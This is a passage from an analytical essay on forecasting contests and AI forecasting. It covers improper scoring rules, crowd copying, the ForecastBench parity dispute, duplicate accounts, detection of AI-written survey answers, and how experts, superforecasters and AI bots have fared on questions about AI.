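Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can strictly reward honesty if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner. A forecaster can choose from infinitely many probabilities, but such a contest can only tell her that she has won or lost, so many different reports must give her the same result. Their solution is a lottery in which better forecasts earn a better chance of winning. For one question with n entrants, a forecaster's chance is

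(1 + the others' average Brier score − her own Brier score) / n

In the example with two people, a forecaster who thinks the event is 80% likely and reports 80%, as her rival does, has a 50% chance of winning. If she reports 90% instead, her chance becomes 51.5% if the event happens and 41.5% if it doesn't. Given her 80% belief, her overall chance falls to 49.5%, and she does best by reporting 80%. With several questions, the organiser averages each person's chances across them.

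The drawback is that luck mostly decides who wins. Suppose 100 people enter, and one of them has an average Brier score of 0.10 while everyone else's is 0.20. This very large lead raises her chance of winning only from 1% to 1.1%. More questions don't help, because the formula can never give anyone more than a 2% chance.

Witkowski and colleagues' second design holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster should eventually win, but in a large contest this takes a very large number of questions. After 10,000 questions, the best of the 100 entrants would on average have won 110 lotteries and each rival about 100, but the luckiest rival would typically have won about 125. The design also guarantees honesty only if forecasters believe that the questions are unrelated, and questions about AI rarely are.

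*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) offers a faster method that is only approximately truthful. If nobody games the contest, the number of questions needed to find a good forecaster grows only logarithmically with the number of entrants, so a small loss of truthfulness may be worth accepting.

Metaculus now divides each tournament's prize pool according to accuracy and participation. This rewards people outside the top few, but some incentive to gamble remains, since someone already doing badly can't lose money by taking a risk. Organisers also can't easily make reputation proportional to accuracy. The title of superforecaster is a prize for finishing in the top 2%, and forecasters who enter many contests can choose to advertise only the ones they won.

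### A platform rule that rewarded exaggeration

Sempere and Lawsen's main finding was that Good Judgment Open, CSET-Foretell and other sites that used software from Cultivate Labs had an improper scoring rule. The sites averaged each forecaster's daily Brier scores up to the day a question resolved. This favours forecasters whose initial probabilities are too high on questions that can resolve early only if the answer is Yes.

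In Sempere and Lawsen's example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks. If it doesn't, the question stays open for a year and resolves as No. A forecaster reports p for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards. If the event happens, her score is (1 − p)². If it doesn't, the first two weeks are only 2/52 of her average, so her score is (2/52) × p². Her expected score is therefore

0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

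which is lowest, and so best, when p is 74%. Reporting the honest 10% gives an expected score of 0.081, while reporting 74% gives 0.026. On a two-year question with a 1% chance of a Yes on the first day and none later, the best first-day report is 88%. Sempere and Lawsen print 99.86% for this case, but their own formula gives the lower figure.

This kind of question is common in AI forecasting. If a platform with this rule asked whether an AI system would cause a major accident within two years, a sensible forecaster could appear far more alarmed than she was. Sempere and Lawsen found a similar pattern on Good Judgment Open, where the crowd's initial forecast that Thailand's prime minister would leave office seemed too high. They doubted that people did this deliberately, since forecasters who learn from their scores would move in the same direction.

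The remedy is to count the unused time after an early resolution, as Metaculus already did in 2021. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed out the flaw to IARPA during the original tournament, but that the other participants had voted against correcting it. It also said that its superforecasters' private platform used a proper scoring rule. In the reply as they report it, Good Judgment didn't mention changing the public site.

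The flaw also affects the evidence for extremising, because moving forecasts away from 50% can improve a score under the improper rule while making the forecasts worse. If an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of a question's life and no chance afterwards, reporting 75% instead of 60% in the first half improves the expected score from 0.168 to 0.150. Sempere and Lawsen think the Good Judgment Project would have won anyway, because its lead over other teams was much larger than any advantage from the flaw.

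Even a proper scoring rule fails if the forecaster doesn't expect to still be participating when the question resolves. On a question about antitrust lawsuits against technology companies, a forecaster in CSET-Foretell's top 1% commented that a Yes would earn him many points, while a No could come only years later, when he probably wouldn't care about his score.

### Choosing questions and copying the crowd

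Sempere and Lawsen show that an average Brier score strongly rewards people for choosing easy questions. To keep an average of 0.09, a forecaster should skip every question whose true probability lies between 10% and 90%, even if she knows the probability exactly. On a question with a true probability of 30%, for example, even a perfect forecast has an expected score of 0.21.

Scoring people by their lead over the crowd removes this incentive but creates another. If the crowd puts a catastrophe at 5% and a forecaster knows it won't happen, reporting 0% gives her a lead of only 0.0025 on that question. Someone whose average lead is larger than that would lower it by answering. The rule therefore discourages good forecasters from correcting the crowd on unlikely events, and most of the important questions about AI risk concern such events. An organiser can prevent both kinds of question selection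 by making everyone answer every question, or by assuming that anyone who skips a question agrees with the crowd.

Forecasters can also improve their scores by waiting until the answer is nearly known. Suppose a question is open for 100 days and someone joins for the last five, when the news has made a Yes almost certain. She forecasts 98% and gets a nearly perfect Brier score for those days. Platforms guard against this by weighting her score by the share of the 100 days she had a forecast in place, so her lead over other forecasters counts for 5% of what it would have if she had held it throughout.

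#### How copying earns points

Metaculus's old points system added up people's scores, so it rewarded answering as many questions as possible. Lawsen and Sempere, one of whom was among the site's top 50 forecasters, estimated that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months just by copying the crowd's median. They found that at least one of the top ten had been less accurate per question than the crowd.

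In November 2023, Metaculus replaced these points with two scores. According to its announcement, the Baseline score compares a forecaster with chance and is summed over questions, while the Peer score compares her with other forecasters and is averaged. Someone who researches a few questions thoroughly can therefore rank highly on the Peer leaderboard.

Peer scores don't stop copying, though. Suppose three people forecast 20%, 50% and 80%, and the event happens. Their average Brier score is 0.31, but someone who copies their average forecast, 50%, gets a better score of 0.25. The gap would be the same if the event didn't happen. Metaculus uses logarithmic scores, but copying still tends to help because a combined forecast is usually better than the typical forecast that went into it.

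A score that compares each forecaster with the crowd's combined forecast would give exactly zero to anyone who copied that forecast. Metaculus used to publish such a score, but most people's scores were negative, and many found this demoralising.

Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast for a period after each question opens. It feared that someone could write a bot that copies the crowd and share it with ten friends, and that the group could win most of a tournament's prize money. A bot that answers 50% until it can see the crowd's forecast will score badly during the hidden period. Forecasters can still copy afterwards, so Metaculus also calculates "spot" scores, which normally count only the forecast each participant has in place when the site reveals the crowd's forecast. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) uses these scores to compare bots with professional forecasters, so neither side can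 gain by copying the Metaculus crowd, though both could still copy a price from Polymarket.

Copying gives points to the wrong people. It also slows the crowd's response to news, because copiers rarely update their forecasts, and it makes the crowd appear to hold more independent forecasts than it does. If 80 of 100 forecasters have copied the first 20, the median contains no more information than those 20 forecasts did.

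### The ForecastBench dispute

The most public argument about copying is over ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs to compare AI forecasters with people. Half of its questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and a RAND forecasting platform. In the main ranking, entrants receive the market price or crowd forecast as it stood about ten days before their own forecasts are due.

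*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that some models simply repeated these prices. Forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5, then the best model in the ranking, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Bastani and colleagues also run a ranking of models that don't receive the prices.

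The dispute began in July 2026 with the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from the company Cassi AI was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions. The institute warned that it had last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024, and that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

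According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), Good Judgment replied later that month that it was unfair to compare new AI systems with human forecasts that were two years old, and raised the possibility of copying. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Its copying objection relied on the 0.994 correlation, which came from GPT-4.5, not Cassi's system.

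Dominus calculated what an entrant would score by submitting the supplied price unchanged. The table uses the site's Brier Index, on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores about 50.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
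| Exact copy of the supplied price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Seeing the market price improved the institute's own models by about 16 points, but they would have done better by copying it exactly. The superforecasters and Cassi's system both did about five points better than a forecast that simply copied the price, so copying the supplied price can't explain Cassi's result. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and one wrote that a market price of 36% was "about right".

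Dominus also compared 527 entries with the market. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better. The test used the market price on the day forecasts were due, although Dominus describes it as the price entrants were shown, which was ten days older. An entrant who copied the older price would therefore tend to score worse than the market. In a fairer comparison, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than they would have by copying the older price exactly.

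Closeness to the market price doesn't prove copying either, because a good independent forecast would often be close to a good market's price. The institute could learn more by showing each entrant the price on a random half of their questions. Dominus proposes an easier step, which is to show on the leaderboard the score that exactly copying the price would earn, so that readers can see how much each entrant added.

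The Brier Index has a smaller flaw. As a reader pointed out to the Forecasting Research Institute, it isn't strictly proper. With only one question, it works like the naive rule described earlier, under which a forecaster does best by claiming certainty. This incentive almost disappears over hundreds of questions, because the index is calculated from the average of all the scores. The institute published a correction and explained that the ranking was unaffected.

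### One person with many accounts

If a platform doesn't check identities, someone with no skill can open many accounts, guess at random on each, and keep the one with the best record. Suppose there are ten questions, each as likely to resolve Yes as No. The chance of guessing at least eight right on a single account is 56 in 1,024, or 5.5%. With 50 accounts, the chance of doing so on at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.055)⁵⁰, or 94%. The owner can then abandon the other 49 accounts and present the remaining record as evidence of skill.

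| Questions | Correct answers needed | One account | At least one of 50 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 5.5% | 94% |
| 20 | 16 | 0.6% | 26% |
| 40 | 32 | 0.009% | 0.5% |

Longer records make it much harder to produce an impressive account by opening many and guessing, but only if the questions are independent. On AI questions that all depend on the speed of progress, two accounts could be enough, one that always expects fast progress and one that always expects slow progress. An organiser who finds a pseudonym with an impressive record should therefore ignore that record and test the account on new questions. A lucky guesser has only a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right again.

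Extra accounts can also change a panel's combined forecast. On the five-person panel described earlier, two more forecasts of 20% raised the median risk of extinction from 0.4% to 3%, and one person with two spare accounts could have supplied both. Sempere and Lawsen point out that if a platform compares people with the average participant, someone can also enter deliberately bad forecasts from puppet accounts to make her real account look better.

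Proxy scores are especially vulnerable to fake accounts. In the earlier example with forecasts of 10%, 20%, 20%, 30% and 70%, the person who said 70% had the worst score, 0.25. If she adds six accounts that also say 70%, the average of everyone else's forecasts rises from 20% to 50% and her score improves to 0.04. Her seven accounts now have the best scores, ahead of the person who said 30%, who scores 0.058.

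There may be a general trade-off between measuring the quality of people's reports and resisting strategic reporting. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2022) used simulations and real data from students who graded each other's work to test schemes that score people by comparing their reports. The schemes that best measured report quality were also highly vulnerable to strategic reporting. Adding a statistical model of how graders behave sometimes improved both measurement and resistance to strategic reporting.

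#### Checking identities without publishing them

Organisers can guard against duplicate accounts by verifying that each belongs to a different person. But some of the most useful forecasters on AI are employees who might lose their jobs for saying publicly that their company's safety measures will fail. If organisers demand real names, these employees may stay away or give the company's official view.

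An organiser can keep most of the benefits of both anonymity and identity checks by verifying identities privately and publishing only pseudonyms. Each person then has one permanent record, which readers can judge without knowing whose it is. An independent body could do the checking so that the organiser never sees the names. Participants would still have to trust somebody with their identity, and a person could still use a friend's identity. Invited panels such as LEAP avoid most of the problem because the organisers choose whom to contact.

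### Answers written by language models

Respondents whose identities have been checked can still have a chatbot answer for them. If 40 of 100 respondents use the same chatbot, the organiser counts one model's forecast 40 times and may mistake the result for agreement among experts. The forecasts might be good, but she wouldn't learn from them what the experts believe. If she extremised them, she would also be treating copies of one forecast as independent evidence.

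Undisclosed use of AI varies greatly between groups of respondents. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They recorded keystrokes, pasted text and switches between browser tabs. Suspected AI use ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm who had used AI, and their figures include people who used it only to improve their writing.

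Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific respondents not to use AI, and none seemed to use it. Suspected use on Prolific was already low, so this could partly be luck, but asking is easy. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use but also lowered answer quality. On a forecasting panel, the same block would inconvenience honest people who draft their reasons elsewhere.

Other researchers look for signs of AI in the text. Magalhaes and Wessel (2025), in *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys*, found 49 suspicious responses in two surveys on Prolific. The signs included repetitive structure, uniform phrasing and superficial personal details. They combined their own reading with an automatic detector, but again couldn't be sure whether AI had written the answers.

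*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) avoided this uncertainty by using three surveys from before 2020, when people must have written the answers themselves, and generating AI answers to the same questions. It measured how often a detector rates a random AI response as more suspicious than a random human one. Guessing would give 50%. The best existing detectors reached 79% to 93% when a model wrote answers from the question alone. When an AI agent imitated a particular respondent throughout the survey, most detectors scored close to 50%.

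The agents' behaviour revealed them more often than their wording did. They answered more optional questions than people did, wrote answers of more uniform length, and rarely gave one- or two-word replies. Wang and colleagues combined such signs and raised the average to 75%, from 61% for the best existing detectors. But when they set their method to wrongly flag 5% of human respondents, it caught only 27.7% of the agents.

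If 200 of 1,000 respondents used such agents, the method would flag about 55 of them and wrongly flag 40 of the 800 honest respondents, so an organiser who excluded everyone flagged would make many mistakes. The method also needs several written answers from each person, so it can't be used in a survey that collects only probabilities.

A forecasting organiser could also put her questions to the leading chatbots and check whether an unusual number of respondents give the same probabilities as the chatbots, although people may agree because they have read the same news. She could also allow AI use and ask people to disclose it, since many good forecasters now use it for research. A flat fee like LEAP's gives anyone interested only in the money little reason to think hard about the questions.

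### Forecasters who want to influence events

Some participants care more about the effect of their forecast than about their score. An expert who wants strict AI laws might report a 50% risk of catastrophe when she believes it is 3%, and an employee of an AI company might report 0.01%. If the question is about extinction by 2100, neither will ever lose points for misreporting under any scoring rule.

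The median protects a panel against one exaggerated or careless forecast. It fails only when many people exaggerate in the same direction, which is possible on a panel recruited from a single movement or industry. An organiser can test for such exaggeration by randomly assigning some experts to answer anonymously and others under their own names. A large difference between the two groups would show that the audience affects the answers, but not which group's answers are sincere.

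Even a forecaster with good intentions may face a conflict between being accurate and doing good, because people respond to forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen point out that during an Ebola outbreak, the most accurate forecast might not be the one that saves the most lives. Suppose an AI safety expert thinks the chance of an accident is 20% if regulators do nothing and 5% if her forecast alarms them into acting. She can't give one honest number without guessing how they will react. The organiser can avoid this by asking for two forecasts, one if regulators act and one if they don't.

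People outside a panel can influence its forecasts with false evidence. In 2017 an unknown pollster called Delphi Analytica published a survey in which the musician Kid Rock led a sitting American senator. Sempere and Lawsen cite a report that the price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to 63 before ending the day at 70. A false claim about a leaked AI model could affect forecasters in the same way.

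#### Control over the outcome

Staff at AI companies can sometimes decide how a question resolves, as in the earlier example of an employee who delays a model's release. How Kalshi's AGI question resolves depends on what a company announces, and a question about which AI system will lead ForecastBench would depend partly on which companies enter. xAI and Google DeepMind have submitted systems, and entrants can remain anonymous.

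Whoever judges the outcome has similar power. In LEAP's question about the speed of AI progress, panelists predict how the panel itself will vote in 2030. Anyone still on the panel then can vote for the scenario that makes their own prediction more accurate. One vote among 339 experts moves the result by only 0.3 percentage points, but 30 people voting together could move it by nearly nine. The old Metaculus question on AGI gave the deciding vote in a dispute to its author and two experts he chose.

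A change in how a benchmark calculates its scores can alter a question's outcome even if nobody intends it to. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' Brier Index on ForecastBench's market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts hadn't changed. Dominus traces the fall to the growing pool of questions, which changed the average difficulty used to calculate the index. A question about whether an AI system would score above 76 could therefore resolve differently depending on the month. Question writers should specify the benchmark version and the date to read the score.

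An organiser should also bar anyone who can affect or judge an outcome from winning prizes on it. She can still keep their forecasts, because these people may know more about the question than anyone else on the panel. If she publishes those forecasts separately and discloses the forecasters' roles, readers can compare them with everyone else's.

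## How accurate have experts, superforecasters and crowds been on AI?

By mid-2025, enough of the XPT's questions had resolved to compare the accuracy of its experts and superforecasters. The tournament had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The Forecasting Research Institute has also published these two figures swapped, as they are in the account given earlier. But Hadshar counts 88 superforecasters who answered the question about extinction from AI, so there must have been 89 superforecasters rather than 80.

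The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions with known outcomes, which were about AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

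### What the XPT's participants expected of AI

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the results AI systems achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
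| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four outcomes, but still gave each one a probability below 50%. Using only the experts' forecasts would have raised the average probability to just about 25%.

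The experts' advantage on AI disappeared in the overall scores partly because they did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

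Specialists expected faster progress than generalists did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology. People who choose to work on a technology may tend to expect a lot of it. If so, the specialists did better on AI partly because it happened to progress quickly, though two technologies are too few to be sure.

Neither group's typical member beat two simple methods, assuming no change and extrapolating the existing trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits both methods. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have beaten assuming no change, but it didn't beat extrapolating the trend.

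### Does short-run accuracy tell us whom to believe about the long run?

In the XPT, the median forecast for the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts. The organisers hoped that the resolved questions would show which group's long-run forecasts to trust, but the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

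A weak link between accuracy and views on risk could still exist. If the accuracy scores had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as only about 0.14, too small to distinguish from zero among 169 people. Most of the questions were also unrelated to AI. But a strong link should have been visible, so these results don't justify dismissing either the worried participants or the sceptical ones.

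A survey after the tournament partly tested whether the superforecasters put the risk so low because they underestimated AI progress. Among the superforecasters who answered it, the median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 had been 0.225%. When the organisers asked them to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070, their median for human extinction by 2100 was 1%. Hadshar describes this as more than a fourfold increase, but the second question, as worded, was about extinction from any cause, and the superforecasters' median for that was already 1% in the main tournament. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The two groups still differed by a factor of six when they assumed the same technology, so most of their disagreement must be about what advanced AI would do.

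The ninth LEAP survey, which ran in May and June 2026, provides more recent forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the experts' median forecasts, under the panel's slow and rapid scenarios for 2030, of a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table compares these with the XPT's forecasts of the same kind of catastrophe.

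| Catastrophe by | XPT superforecasters (2022) | XPT experts (2022) | LEAP experts, slow progress (2026) | LEAP experts, rapid progress (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 2% | 10% |

Even if progress is rapid, LEAP's experts put the risk by 2100 below the XPT experts' 12%. The two panels recruited different kinds of experts, so this doesn't show that experts have become less worried since 2022.

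Superforecasters are not always less worried than experts. LEAP asked both groups about a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance and the median expert 62%. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that such an event happens by 2031 if it happens at all, which makes the overall chance by 2031 roughly one in six. Organisers will be able to check the 2031 forecast within a few years.

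### Forecasts that AI has since overtaken

Forecasters also underestimated AI progress before the XPT. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on MATH and MMLU. Progress was faster than forecasters expected, both in that contest and in his follow-up for 2023. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes both contests and reports that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did.

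LEAP's panelists had seen all of this when they answered a question in November and December 2025 about LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the "Hard" problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's set of problems soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

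The size of this miss depends on very few problems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set contained only 15, so GPT-5.2 had solved five where the median expert expected about two. When the survey went out, the four leading models had each solved one problem and together had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 added only two to that total. The question also counts the best result from several small, noisy tests, so it will resolve at 33% or higher even if later models do worse on new problem sets. Such a rule tends to produce high outcomes, which forecasters may not have allowed for.

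The eighth survey, in April and May 2026, asked about a measure from the research organisation METR, the length of software task (in human working time) that an AI system completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while people were still answering, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. More than four-fifths of the increase that experts had expected by December had happened within three weeks. The experts' forecast isn't yet wrong, but a slightly better model would exceed it. Their forecast implied that the task length would double about every seven months.

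In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a study of how large language models might help people cause epidemics. Most of its experts expected that no model would match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving until after 2030. But when the researchers commissioned a test, OpenAI's o3 already matched such a team. The median expert had said that this ability would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%. The 1.5% forecast therefore already applied, but someone who read only the unconditional forecast would have taken the risk to be 0.3%.

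Metaculus's crowd made a similar mistake about the Metaculus Cup, the site's seasonal tournament of about fifty questions, which is open to people and bots. In July 2026 the crowd gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. A bot won on 5 September, and other AI systems came second and fifth, as the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported.

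One such miss is weak evidence of bias. A fair test of Metaculus's record would take every resolved question about when an AI milestone would arrive and count how many came earlier than the crowd expected and how many came later. A list of famous misses can't replace this count, because people remember the milestones that surprised them and forget those that arrived on schedule or didn't arrive at all.

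### Poor skill, a shared lean, or one surprise?

General lack of skill is the least likely explanation for the XPT's misses on AI, since the same people were far more accurate than the public across the 38 questions. Bad luck is harder to rule out. The four AI outcomes weren't independent, because the same advances in language models contributed to all of them. Had they been independent, the chance that all four would happen would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. If a single cause decided all four, the chance could have been as high as the lowest of the four probabilities, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. In that case, the experts were somewhat unlucky, while the superforecasters were either very unlucky or wrong about AI.

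Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written after conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports their argument that people made one error between 2022 and 2026, underestimating AI progress, and that this error explains the many wrong forecasts. If they are right, future forecasts might be as likely to be too high as too low.

The later misses count against this view. Forecasters who were surprised in 2022 had time to raise their forecasts by 2025, yet the LEAP experts' forecasts about programming were again too low. The evidence is thin, for the reasons given above. A better test is whether people keep revising their forecasts in the same direction. Unbiased forecasters can't predict the direction of their next revision, because they would already have made any change they could foresee.

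LEAP has begun collecting data for this test. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked panelists how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A single upward revision may be a reasonable response to news, but if the next three surveys also show increases of this size, the panel will have been reacting too slowly.

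A shared method could produce such a lean. Skilled forecasters usually start from past frequencies and adjust a little for current conditions. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI may be a field where this does worse than reasoning from one big idea, in this case scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers use more computing power and data. The past frequency of machines winning a gold medal in mathematics is zero until the first win, but the trend in test scores may already indicate when that win will come. Trend extrapolation did well in the XPT, which fits this explanation, though that result covers all subjects and not AI alone. An organiser can easily give panelists a trend line to start from, provided she also warns them that trends end.

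### Should AI experts get more weight?

The XPT's four AI outcomes are the best argument for giving experts more weight. The experts gave these outcomes, on (geometric) average, 2.8 times the probability that the superforecasters did. An organiser who started with equal confidence in the two groups should raise her confidence in the experts to about 98% if she treats the four outcomes as independent, or to about 74% if she treats them as a single piece of evidence. This rough calculation depends heavily on whether the outcomes were related. Astral Codex Ten also says that AI experts, including safety advocates, have in the past predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters.

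In Steinhardt's contests, by contrast, experts did worse than the forecasters. "Expert" is also a broad label. Someone who publishes on computer vision may have little in common, as a forecaster, with someone who has spent years thinking about AI timelines, and the XPT's experts included many people of the second kind.

On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts. In LEAP's eighth survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037 for the public. The conditional median date for AGI was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts. Superforecasters also moved almost twice as far as experts on Silver's scale. If an organiser gave experts more weight to correct for underestimates of progress, the panel would forecast even slower progress on these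 questions.

The tournament will provide more evidence in 2030. One of its questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A Yes would strongly favour the experts, but a No would only slightly favour the superforecasters, because both groups thought it very likely.

For questions about AI capabilities, it is reasonable to give somewhat more weight to people who have forecast AI well before, whichever group they belong to. No one has a track record of forecasting extinction, and the groups disagree much more about it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 22-person project on indicators of AI risk, the published estimates of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 were 20% for the worried group, all of them experts, and 0.12% for the sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters.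 A combined estimate would depend largely on the weight given to each group, so the organiser should publish both numbers.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

Panels may soon also have to decide how much weight to give AI forecasters. These are usually language models inside programs that make them search for news, consider several lines of evidence and combine repeated estimates. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested models on 464 Metaculus questions. The best appeared to beat the site's human crowd but were significantly less accurate than a group of expert forecasters.

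Metaculus has since run the most careful comparison. In each tournament, ten of its professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the bots, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so that luck on the shared ones doesn't affect the choice. It then compares the two teams' combined forecasts. The table gives the bots' average score against the professionals, with earlier intervals from *AI forecasting in 2026*. Zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals were better.

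| Tournament | Bots' score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not significant (p = 0.935) |

The score is logarithmic, so on a yes-or-no question, −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower, in relative terms, than the professionals did, and −1.25 means about 1% lower.

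Metaculus reports that in spring 2026 the professionals scored better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. The bots did worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and better on questions about quantities, though there were only 21 of those. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. By summer only four did, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

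ForecastBench uses different questions and finds similar results. When the Forecasting Research Institute reported parity in July 2026, it meant that it could no longer detect a difference between the best AI systems and the superforecasters on the main ranking. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi AI's system, about 0.15 for xAI's two entries and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. A p-value of 0.14 might well occur if the superforecasters were slightly better but the test was too small to prove it, so it doesn't show that the two are equally good.

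In LEAP's fifth survey, published only five months earlier, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat this benchmark's human baseline by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. AI has only matched the baseline so far, but these forecasts also seem to have been too late. Some of the superforecasters who gave early dates had said that an AI win wouldn't mean much. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one who said that, with so many systems entering every two weeks, one would eventually beat the baseline by chance.

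#### Objections to the parity claim

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts are old and that the superforecasters, who normally work in teams and revise often, made them largely alone and rarely updated them. The AI systems answer newer questions, so the institute has to estimate how hard those questions would have been for the superforecasters. It concedes that this estimate becomes less reliable with time. It planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026.

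The baseline is also unfair to AI. A reader of Bastani and colleagues' post pointed out that the benchmark compares one model's forecast with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters, which is usually much more accurate than a typical member's. AI may already forecast better than an individual superforecaster.

Good Judgment also argues that looking up data helps on many of the questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, while its clients ask about situations with little data. It cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system only matched the market on American interest-rate decisions. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters kept the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but a single correct forecast is weak evidence that their certainty was justified. Good Judgment's remark that Metaculus's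 professionals were leading "by a large margin" was out of date once the spring results appeared.

In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares results like those in the Metaculus Cup to exhibition matches. He thinks AI forecasters now perform close to the level of skilled people, which he denied a year earlier. On short-term questions like those in these contests, the safest reading is that the best AI systems and the best small teams of people are too close in performance to say which is better.

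### AI forecasters on a panel about AI risk

Low cost is the strongest reason to use automated forecasting systems. Astral Codex Ten paid $8 for a forecast on whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040, and the system took five minutes and cited 212 sources. At $8 per question, an organiser could rerun a panel's questions every week and use changes in the forecasts to choose which questions human panelists should revisit.

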